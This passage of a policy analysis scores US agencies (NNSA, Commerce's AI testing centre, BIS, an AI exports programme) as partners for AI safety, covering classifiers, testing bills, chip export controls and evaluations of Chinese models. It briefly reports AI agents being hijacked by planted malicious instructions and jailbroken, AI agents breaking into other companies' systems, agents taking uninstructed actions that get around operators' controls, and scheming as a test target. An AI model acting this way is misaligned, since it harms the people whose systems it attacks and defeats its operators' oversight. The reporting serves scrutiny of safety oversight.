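3. Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The number comes from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
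4. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

The classifier mislabelled 3.8 per cent of the test prompts. All the errors were concerning prompts that it missed, and they made up 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts. Concerning prompts were therefore about 73 per cent of the test set (3.8 divided by 5.2), or about 219 of the 300 prompts. The classifier missed 11 of these, and only about 81 prompts were harmless.

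No false alarms on 81 harmless prompts is an encouraging result, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Concerning cases are also far rarer in real conversations than in the test. Suppose 10,000 users discuss nuclear weapons and 10 of them want to build one. A system with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 100 innocent people along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

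The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. Another tool then reviewed flagged conversations in groups and correctly cleared these. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing that it was running. This is a small but fairly convincing success, although the company was reporting on its own product.

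A classifier runs on the developer's servers, so it offers no protection when someone uses a stolen model or one that anyone can download. The list of warning signs presumably also leaves out the most secret ones. But the method is easy to copy, and Anthropic said it would share it with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Why the NNSA gets a 3

Testing AI models for nuclear knowledge is clearly defensive, and the NNSA has less of a conflict of interest in it than the National Security Agency does with software flaws. The National Security Agency can use a new flaw in Windows to spy, but the NNSA already knows how to build warheads, so it gains no weapon by learning that a chatbot can describe one. A three-month delay in a model's release would not obviously hurt anyone on the testing side.

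But the testing is only a small part of the agency's work. Most of its effort goes into keeping warheads ready for use, so the agency as a whole gets a 1 for its mission.

On China, the agency's head, Brandon Williams, said in the Genesis announcement that the NNSA would use AI to help the US keep "an unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries". A 1 seems fair because Williams was describing what he wants AI for, though a quotation in a press release is weak evidence and the warheads would need the same care if every Chinese AI laboratory closed. Ignoring the remark would raise the score to 2 and the agency's total to 4, which passes under both rules.

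The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Sen. Manchin's office, says the department's stockpile programme has both classified and unclassified computing. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, could run a frontier model for many users. But the NNSA bought such machines mainly to simulate nuclear warheads, which the US stopped test-exploding in 1992, and those simulations neither test nor build AI models. The score of 1 reflects uncertainty about how much AI work these machines now do.

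The NNSA's conduct since January is much harder to follow than Gil's, because classified tests don't produce a public list of winners. The classifier results date from August 2025 and can't show how well the classifier handles the far more capable models of late 2026. In July 2026 two members of the House, Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, evidently didn't think voluntary co-operation was enough and introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would make testing for nuclear risks compulsory for large AI developers. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the bill would cover companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and that the department would report to Congress every year.

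### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had already proposed something much broader. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a programme to test any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times that amount.

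Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Testers would look for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use as a weapon by a hostile state, and scheming, where a system deceives the people in charge of it. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

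A developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. At the minimum rate, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, less than 0.5% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

The penalties apply only to developers that refuse to co-operate. A developer that co-operates fully, fails every test and receives an alarming report could still release the model immediately. This may be deliberate, since the senators meant the programme to gather evidence for later laws, but it makes the bill much weaker than a reader would expect from the fines.

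The bill was introduced on 29 September 2025 and went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows that it had got no further by mid-2026. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into other companies' systems, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". In October, Hawley also tried a different approach, a bill with Senator Chris Murphy to make companies liable when their agents hack.

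The testing bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, and the senators will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

Other members of Congress would put the testers elsewhere or give them more power. Under Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, developers would give the NSA access for 30 days and could generally release a model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Jacobs and Maloy joined Don Beyer in November to outline a broader bill with emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For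 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) leaves open which agency would use that authority.

### Is the Energy Department the right home?

The department has real advantages. Its laboratories already employ cleared scientists and guard bomb designs. They also own machines large enough to run a frontier model, so testers wouldn't have to work on a developer's servers. The NNSA has shown that it can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use. The senators' proposal does well on the second test, because it mentions rival states only as countries that might turn a model into a weapon.

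The most serious objection is that the energy secretary would run both the tests and Genesis. The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe until Congress split up the agency. Wright would face the same conflict if his testers wanted to publish a damaging report about a company that was giving Genesis free computing.

The lack of new funding makes this worse. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the senators included none, so the secretary would have to take staff and computing from programmes whose managers already think they have too little. The *Review* also argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines already amounts to regulation in practice, and would certainly grow into active regulation. Supporters might welcome that, but it would make choosing the wrong department a more serious mistake.

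Collecting the weights of every leading model in one department would also create an attractive target for spies. The laboratories are used to protecting secrets, and many developers probably have weaker security, but a single break-in could expose several companies' models at once. Testers could reduce the danger by deleting each model when they finish.

The bill would also have the secretary propose options for managing superintelligence, including "nationalization". A government takeover might slow development if its purpose were safety. But the department's flagship programme is modelled on the Manhattan Project, so a takeover could just as easily become a crash programme, and Beijing would probably assume it was one.

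Most of these problems come from where the programme would sit within the department, and Congress could fix them with a few amendments. It could give the testers their own budget and reserved computing hours, and have their director report to Congress as well as to the secretary, as the head of the Pentagon's test office does. It could also let the director delay a release for a fixed period after a bad result. With these changes, the programme could score 2 on all three tests. If Congress passed the bill as written and the secretary gave the programme to Gil, the programme would probably score no higher than 1 for its mission.

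## The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department exists mainly to help American business, and three of its offices affect AI. One tests models, one controls exports of chips and technology, and one promotes foreign sales of American AI. The scores use documents dated up to 31 January 2026.

| Office | Mission | China | Compute | Total | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now CAISSI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Low |
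| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | High |
| American AI Exports Program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Low |

CAISI passes both rules and the exports programme fails both. BIS fails the total rule but passes the veto rule, so whether it counts as a safety partner depends on which rule the reader prefers.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop the science of testing AI for dangers. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to new models. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested one model from each company before release and published the results.

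In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it six tasks. The department complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

| Task | Reading under the first test |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on securing AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Defensive |
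| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons | Defensive |
| Compare American and adversary AI, and assess the state of international competition | Belongs in the second test |
| Look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Defensive |
| Coordinate testing with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies | Unclear |
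| Protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure US dominance of standards | Promotion |

None of the tasks mentions people losing control of AI. The sixth task also has the centre arguing against some foreign rules that safety researchers might support.

The renaming as CAISSI in autumn 2026 changed much less. In late November the office's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, listed nearly the same six tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". Loss of control did return to the centre's work. In October it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, for cases in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that get around their operators' controls. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA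 and CISA, 2026), asks developers to check their containment before restarting an agent, notify the government and share information publicly.

### What the centre found out about DeepSeek and Kimi

The centre's best-known work before the scoring date was two evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* has six main findings.

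| Finding | Safety or national standing? |
|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Standing |
| One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance | Standing |
| Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work | Safety |
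| With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models | Safety |
| DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Some of each |
| Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025 | Standing, though it also shows how many users the flaws could affect |

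Lutnick presented all this as a contest. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said.

The hijacking result is probably the most useful for safety. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and copied users' login details. A company that wants an AI agent to read its customers' emails needs to know this, wherever the model comes from. The jailbreak result matters less than it seems, because criminals can download DeepSeek's models and strip out the safeguards instead of using a jailbreak. The 94 per cent figure matters mainly to honest businesses that offer the model to the public.

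The second evaluation, published in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

| Benchmark | Best American model | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
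| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

"Trailing far behind" fairly describes DeepSeek's hacking scores but not its general knowledge scores, where the gap was about one point. Kimi beat every American model in the comparison on one of the two mathematics tests.

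The hacking rows can be used to assess either national standing or safety. Someone interested in national standing will compare Kimi with the best American model. For safety, the comparison between Kimi and DeepSeek is more important, because anyone can download both. The better of the two scored 14 points higher than before on one hacking test and made no progress on the other. NIST described the overall improvement as modest.

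Kimi also repeated about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, against 7 per cent in English. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage. NIST's summary includes no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi, so this evaluation focused even more on national standing than the first.

### Why CAISI gets a 5

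Three of CAISI's six tasks are defensive and only one is plainly promotional. CAISI publishes no metric, so its score depends on the question about delay. If a company postponed a model by three months, nobody at the centre would miss a target. CAISI therefore gets a 2, though a stricter scorer might give it a 1 for its work against foreign regulation.

The centre scores 1 on China because it must measure the gap but isn't judged by its size. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick used the results to boast. But the centre would have done its job just as well if it had found China ahead, and in December it reported "growing depth" in China's AI sector.

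The centre has no frontier compute, so it gets a 2 on the third test. A reader could lower this to a 1 because developers can withdraw the access they give the centre to their unreleased models. If the mission score were also lowered to a 1, the total would be 3, and the centre would pass the veto but miss the required total. If only one of the two scores were lowered, it would pass both.

### The centre's bad year

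In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned in July. Commerce gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting director of the centre since then.

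In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This looked like a change of policy because, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the White House had until then put speed ahead of guardrails to beat China. A few days later the announcement disappeared from the centre's website. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

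In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd then asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the centre for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses about DeepSeek's flaws.

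The pause was incomplete, because in July the centre published assessments of two more Chinese models. The first covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese models that anyone can download.

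The other assessment, done with the British institute, tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. One test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking. This is a safety finding because it means that a model Moonshot planned to let anyone download can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help.

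Neither July summary includes a censorship score. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why the White House had removed both directors and blocked reports, and whether the centre would test Chinese models for propaganda again. He wanted answers by 1 September. Both Khanna and Budd defended the centre largely as a source of information about China. Congress may therefore save its publications but push them towards comparing countries, which would lower the centre's score on the second test.

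By November the centre had "stopped publishing its research", according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The October guidance on agents is an exception, but the centre seems to have released no assessment of a model since July. Every model assessment it published under the CAISI name covered Chinese models, whereas the AI Safety Institute had published tests of American ones. The centre still tests American models before release, but the public has to rely on the developers' accounts of what it finds.

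The centre is also short of money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund adds $5 million a year, for a total of about $15 million. AP puts the British institute's budget at eight times the centre's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. The multiples differ because AP leaves out the loan, and both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million. The centre has about 30 staff.

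Congress could fix some of this. No statute sets out the centre's tasks, so the evidence behind its mission score is weak and the next secretary can rewrite the mission. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. The bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer reported that some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments. War would be a poor choice if the move put the testers under the officials who run the Pentagon's 30-day fielding rule.

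### Is reporting to the White House good or bad for the centre?

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, The Information reported, according to CNA. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

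Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings on subjects as serious as biological weapons to please the AI companies. The White House gave them reason for this fear in the spring, when it deleted an announcement, removed a director and paused the reports. An informal arrangement also leaves no record of who asked for a change to a report.

Supporters think, with some reason, that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. In 2026 the centre's independence inside Commerce gave it almost no influence. It apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model, and its results hardly affected the decision, according to Transformer. Some officials would rather give the testing to the NSA, Gold reported, so White House support might help the centre survive.

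Both readings could be right, since the centre could gain influence over private decisions while losing the freedom to contradict the president in public. The most important question for a researcher thinking of joining is who can change a report. If the director signs the findings and sends them to the developer and the White House at the same time, testing would keep most of its benefit even if the public saw nothing.

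### How refusing to sell chips can help or hurt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced technology American companies may export, and to whom. Since October 2022 its rules have restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China.

Export controls on chips slow a rival by making training more expensive. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the limits, and it calculates at roughly a seventh the speed of the company's H200. A Chinese developer limited to the H20 would need about seven times as many chips to train a model in the same time, plus the electricity to run them and the wiring to connect them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for his company than money.

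If China slows down and the US doesn't, the American lead widens. People who think a lead gives the US time to work on safety will count this as protection, even when the blocked chips would have gone to a shopping website.

Export controls can also make the rival work harder on its own chips. China has put state money into its chip industry, including a fund of about $47 billion announced in 2024. But the first of these funds dates from 2014, eight years before the American controls, so Beijing already wanted its own chips. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, which they had lacked while Nvidia's were better and easy to get. It is hard to judge how much this speeds up Chinese AI, because the industry might have caught up at about the same pace with state money alone.

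The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to weigh the wider lead against the extra hostility. In it, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the trailing side's enmity, since the trailing side has to decide whether to drop its precautions to catch up. An American lead of 0.3 and a Chinese enmity of 0.5 therefore give a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.4 and China's enmity stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.8. If the controls also raise China's enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 50 per cent.

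In this model, controls make the world safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase China's enmity. Nobody can measure either quantity well, and the model leaves out the chance that a rival without chips drops out of the race. Still, it gives supporters of chip controls a reason to care how Beijing sees the controls, and to prefer narrow rules with a stated purpose to broad ones that look like an attempt to keep China poor.

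### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. On 13 January 2026 BIS changed its policy from presuming it would refuse a licence for such a chip to considering each application on its merits.

Under the new policy, the seller has to show that the sales won't leave American customers short, and a laboratory in the US has to test the chips. The buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers and may not use the chips for military purposes. For each product, the seller may ship to China at most half the volume it ships to customers in the US. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

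Some of these licence conditions are meant to prevent harms, such as military use, while others serve the commercial aim of protecting American supply. The limit of one half could still allow many chips, and it would rise as American sales grow.

In late January, news reports said the first Chinese approvals covered about 400,000 H200 chips for a handful of large internet companies. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, about five times the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger and more than a third of Colossus 2. If they were all in one place, the chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 24 days, under the same assumptions as before. The buyers would more likely divide them among several sites and use many of them to serve customers.

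Chips affect the race only once they arrive, and few had arrived. In late February Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts, but that the company had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in 2025. If China turns down chips it could buy, US refusals to sell them can't be its only reason for wanting self-sufficiency.

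The US reversed its H20 policy within about three months in 2025, so a scorer working later in 2026 should check the current licence policy before relying on January's. Nvidia's quarterly accounts are the best public check on what actually reached China, though they miss smuggled chips.

### Why BIS gets a 3

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, requires the government to restrict exports that would strengthen a hostile military and to keep American industry competitive and in the lead. The mission therefore scores a 1. Revenue from the H200 gives the government a second reason to approve exports, much as the Minerals Management Service collected money from the drilling it regulated. But the money goes to the Treasury, so it puts more pressure on the White House than on the BIS official who reads the application.

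BIS explained its 2022 rules mainly by the danger of Chinese military modernisation, which is a threat reference. But a few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. BIS gets a 1 on China because the lead is one goal among several. It also gets a 1 for compute, because it refuses sales of whole classes of chips regardless of their intended use, though in January it began to license some of them. Its leverage is high because it can block or allow the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips.

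These scores follow the wording of the rules, but readers who disagree about an American lead won't accept all of them:

| Reader's view | Refusing chips to China | Selling chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| A lead gives time for safety | Protects that time | Gives some of it away |
| Pursuing a lead speeds up the race | Gives China a reason to hurry | May calm China, but adds compute to the race |

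The first camp could count refusals as defence and raise the mission and compute scores to 2, which would bring BIS to 5. The second camp could treat the lead as the real purpose and lower the China score to 0, and BIS would then fail both rules. No other Commerce Department office's score changes this much over a single disagreement. The camps might agree on BIS's work to catch smugglers, if only because a rule gives nobody more time if criminals ignore it.

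### Export controls on American models

BIS's export controls can also restrict American developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was too dangerous to release to the public. The Commerce Department later imposed an export-control ban that forced the company to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, the public version. Gold reported that officials feared users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government's response was overblown and had no technical basis. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to government-approved partners. Both companies later released their models widely.

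The ban is the clearest case in 2026 of a US office making a company withdraw a frontier model. The process behind it looks poor, in part because nobody published a standard that Anthropic could meet. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, was one of at least seven officials who discussed the government's first response to Mythos, according to Transformer, and business leaders with influence over the president also had input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to reopen access.

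Commerce already has testers who can tell whether a safeguard fails and a bureau, BIS, that can stop a sale. A written rule could connect them. For example, if a model does badly in the centre's tests, BIS could hold it back for up to 60 days while the company repairs it. Export law is a poor basis for such a rule because it is meant to control what foreigners receive, and a dangerous model can also do harm at home. A president could also use the rule against a company he dislikes, a realistic worry given the government's treatment of Anthropic. A published standard and a fixed time limit would make that harder.

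### Promoting American AI abroad

The third office is the easiest to score. In July 2025, Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. The department's International Trade Administration launched it that October. Companies assemble packages of chips, software, models and applications, and the government promotes them to foreign buyers (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*).

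The programme's success is measured by sales, so its mission score is 0. Its China score is also 0, because the order defines the goal in terms of American leadership and adversaries' failure to make sales. The programme neither owns nor licenses chips, but it can steer government support to particular chip exports, so its compute score is 1. It would still fail both rules with a compute score of 0 or 2. Its leverage was low in January because it had barely started.

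A race for customers is less dangerous than a race to build the most capable model, and the programme can be defended on safety grounds. A foreign hospital that doesn't buy an American system may well download a Chinese one, and the centre's DeepSeek results suggest that an agent built on the Chinese system would be easier to hijack. But foreign sales also pay for the next round of training, and each large chip export adds computing power in a country whose security the US doesn't control. An office that depends on sales has little reason to ask whether the buyer can keep the chips secure.

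The programme's San Francisco office, the National AI Center, opened in March 2026 and soon also began helping AI companies sell to the US government. Commerce's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, said at an event that he wants the center to be an "evaluative office" that works with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main buyer, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. At the same event, the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, asked for ways to deploy technology before a purchase goes through a year of procurement.

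CAISI already has an agreement with GSA to help evaluate AI that agencies may buy, according to NIST. GSA could therefore get advice on the same product from two parts of Commerce, CAISI's testers and the export office's specialists. If GSA wants to know whether a model is safe, it should ask CAISI. But the export office will usually be faster, and an agency in a hurry may rely on its evaluation alone.

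## How the scores compare with what the agencies did

Eleven offices have scores from documents dated before February 2026, so their conduct from February to early December can be used to check those scores. The Super Intelligence Force's scores date from December, so it has no later conduct to compare. The comparison leaves out the CIA because its score reflected only how little outsiders know about it.

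A passing score matches what the office did if the office kept looking for dangers and could make its findings known. A failing score matches if the office put delivery, sales or the American lead first. A score of 1 on every test matches if the office did some of both.

| Office | Mission | China | Compute | Total | Leverage | Total rule | Veto | Did conduct match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
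| Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, now SIO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Pentagon's operational test office | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Low for AI | Pass | Pass | No |
| DARPA's assurance programmes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Low | Pass | Pass | Can't tell |
| NSA's AI Security Center | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Low | Pass | Pass | Yes, on thin evidence |
| NSA's signals-intelligence side | 0 to 1 | 1? | 1? | 2 to 3 | High | Fail | Unclear | Can't tell |
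| IARPA's AI security programmes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Low | Pass | Pass | Can't tell |
| Genesis Mission leadership | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| NNSA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Low for AI | Fail | Pass | Can't tell |
| Commerce's testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Low | Pass | Pass | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | High | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| American AI Exports Program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Low | Fail | Fail | Yes |
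| Super Intelligence Force (December score) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | High | Pass | Pass | Too early |

### Five hits, two misses and four unknowns

The Pentagon's AI office is the clearest case of a score matching what an agency did. In November the department still described the office's job as getting tools to soldiers "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The exports programme's score also matched, since the programme spent the year helping companies sell.

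The other three hits are weaker. Genesis delivered projects, as its score predicted, but few of them give another country a reason to hurry, so someone who judged by harm instead of conduct might call it a miss. BIS licensed chips for China, and its department also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which fits a mixed score, but a mixed score is hard to contradict. The warnings that support the NSA centre's score were issued in the name of the whole agency, so the centre may have had little to do with them.

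The four unknowns are all research programmes or offices that work mostly in secret. Their scores may be right, but no public evidence confirms them, and outsiders most need reliable scores for secret offices.

Five correct predictions out of seven is a poor basis for confidence in the scores. Tossing a coin for each office would get at least five right about 23 per cent of the time, and predicting that every office would disappoint a safety partner would also have got at least five right. The offices aren't independent cases either, since the same president appoints the people above all of them.

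The count also depends on what "match" means. If a passing office only had to keep a defensive task, both misses would become hits, and seven out of seven would happen by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. The stricter meaning is more useful to a researcher choosing a partner, but a scorer could easily make the procedure look good by choosing the looser one.

Hindsight could have biased the count as well as the scores, because the same person scored the offices and judged their conduct. A better test would have one person score each office from its documents and another, who hasn't seen the scores, describe what the office did. Better still, someone could score the offices now, write down what each score predicts and check the predictions in December 2027.

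### Which test did the work?

The mission and China tests are separate and sometimes give different scores. Of the ten offices with a single January score on each, five got the same score on both and five got scores one point apart. None got a 0 on one and a 2 on the other, although both combinations are possible. The invented Model Security Centre, for example, had a defensive task but used its lead over China as its headline figure.

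Under the veto, the mission test alone would give the same verdicts as all three tests, because every office with a definite 0 on any test also has a 0 for mission.

Under the total rule, the mission test alone can't determine the verdicts, because five offices scored 1 on it, and three of them passed while two failed. Adding either the China test or the compute test would have been enough to separate the two groups. With two tests, an equivalent pass mark is 3 out of 4, and dropping any one of the three tests leaves all eleven January verdicts the same.

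The compute test changes the result only for the Force, which would score 2 out of 4 and fail without it. The Force passes the total rule because it owns no chips, which is hardly evidence that it will reduce risk. A scorer could fairly leave the compute test blank for an office with no frontier compute and judge the office on the other two tests.

The tests might overlap less in a larger sample. A single memo from Hegseth supplied most of the evidence for the Pentagon AI office's three zeros, so they aren't three separate findings. The China test is still worth keeping for an office that has a protective task but reports on the American lead. If the Pentagon comes to own tens of billions of dollars of AI infrastructure, the compute test will also have more to measure.

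### Why two good scores went wrong

The January documents were right about the Commerce centre's task. It was still testing models inside government after officials told it in June to stop publishing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But the centre lost control over its own findings, and none of the three tests measures that control.

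Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who silenced the centre, though he had pushed for security to count for more in judging models. By contrast, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. So some of the officials who silenced the centre took the dangers seriously and wanted more control over the testing. A test based only on whether an office's superiors favour speed or defence would miss this.

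Whether a civilian or a security agency runs the testing matters to the public. A civilian agency could share its findings with outside researchers, and analysts told the paper that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took over. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. Car buyers can use those results even if the government never bans the car.

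The Pentagon's operational test office got the best score in the table, 6 out of 6, but by August it had taken all its public reports off its website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. The law requires the office to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A department official said the office removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them.

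That worry is reasonable, since a model can combine hundreds of documents that no analyst would have time to read together. But many of the reports had been public for years, so a foreign service could already have copies. The office could also have removed the sensitive passages from the newer reports.

Its staff had also been cut by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent, according to Military Times. Hegseth's order removed only about half the staff, so the 74 per cent figure may include contractors. In June the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, warned that the Pentagon's drive to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to catch problems. Hegseth had ordered the cut eight months before the scoring date, and it was the reason for the "low" in the leverage column, but it was not apparent from the 6 alone.

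The administration has also withheld key documents about the voluntary testing framework that followed the June order. It did so after agreeing in September to settle a records lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### A fourth question

Both misses suggest asking whether an office needs its superiors' permission to publish an unwelcome finding or stop something they want. An office gets a 2 if a law or published rule lets it do either without permission, a 1 if it can act but its superiors can reverse the decision, and a 0 if it needs their permission. If there is too little public evidence to decide, it gets a 1 with a question mark.

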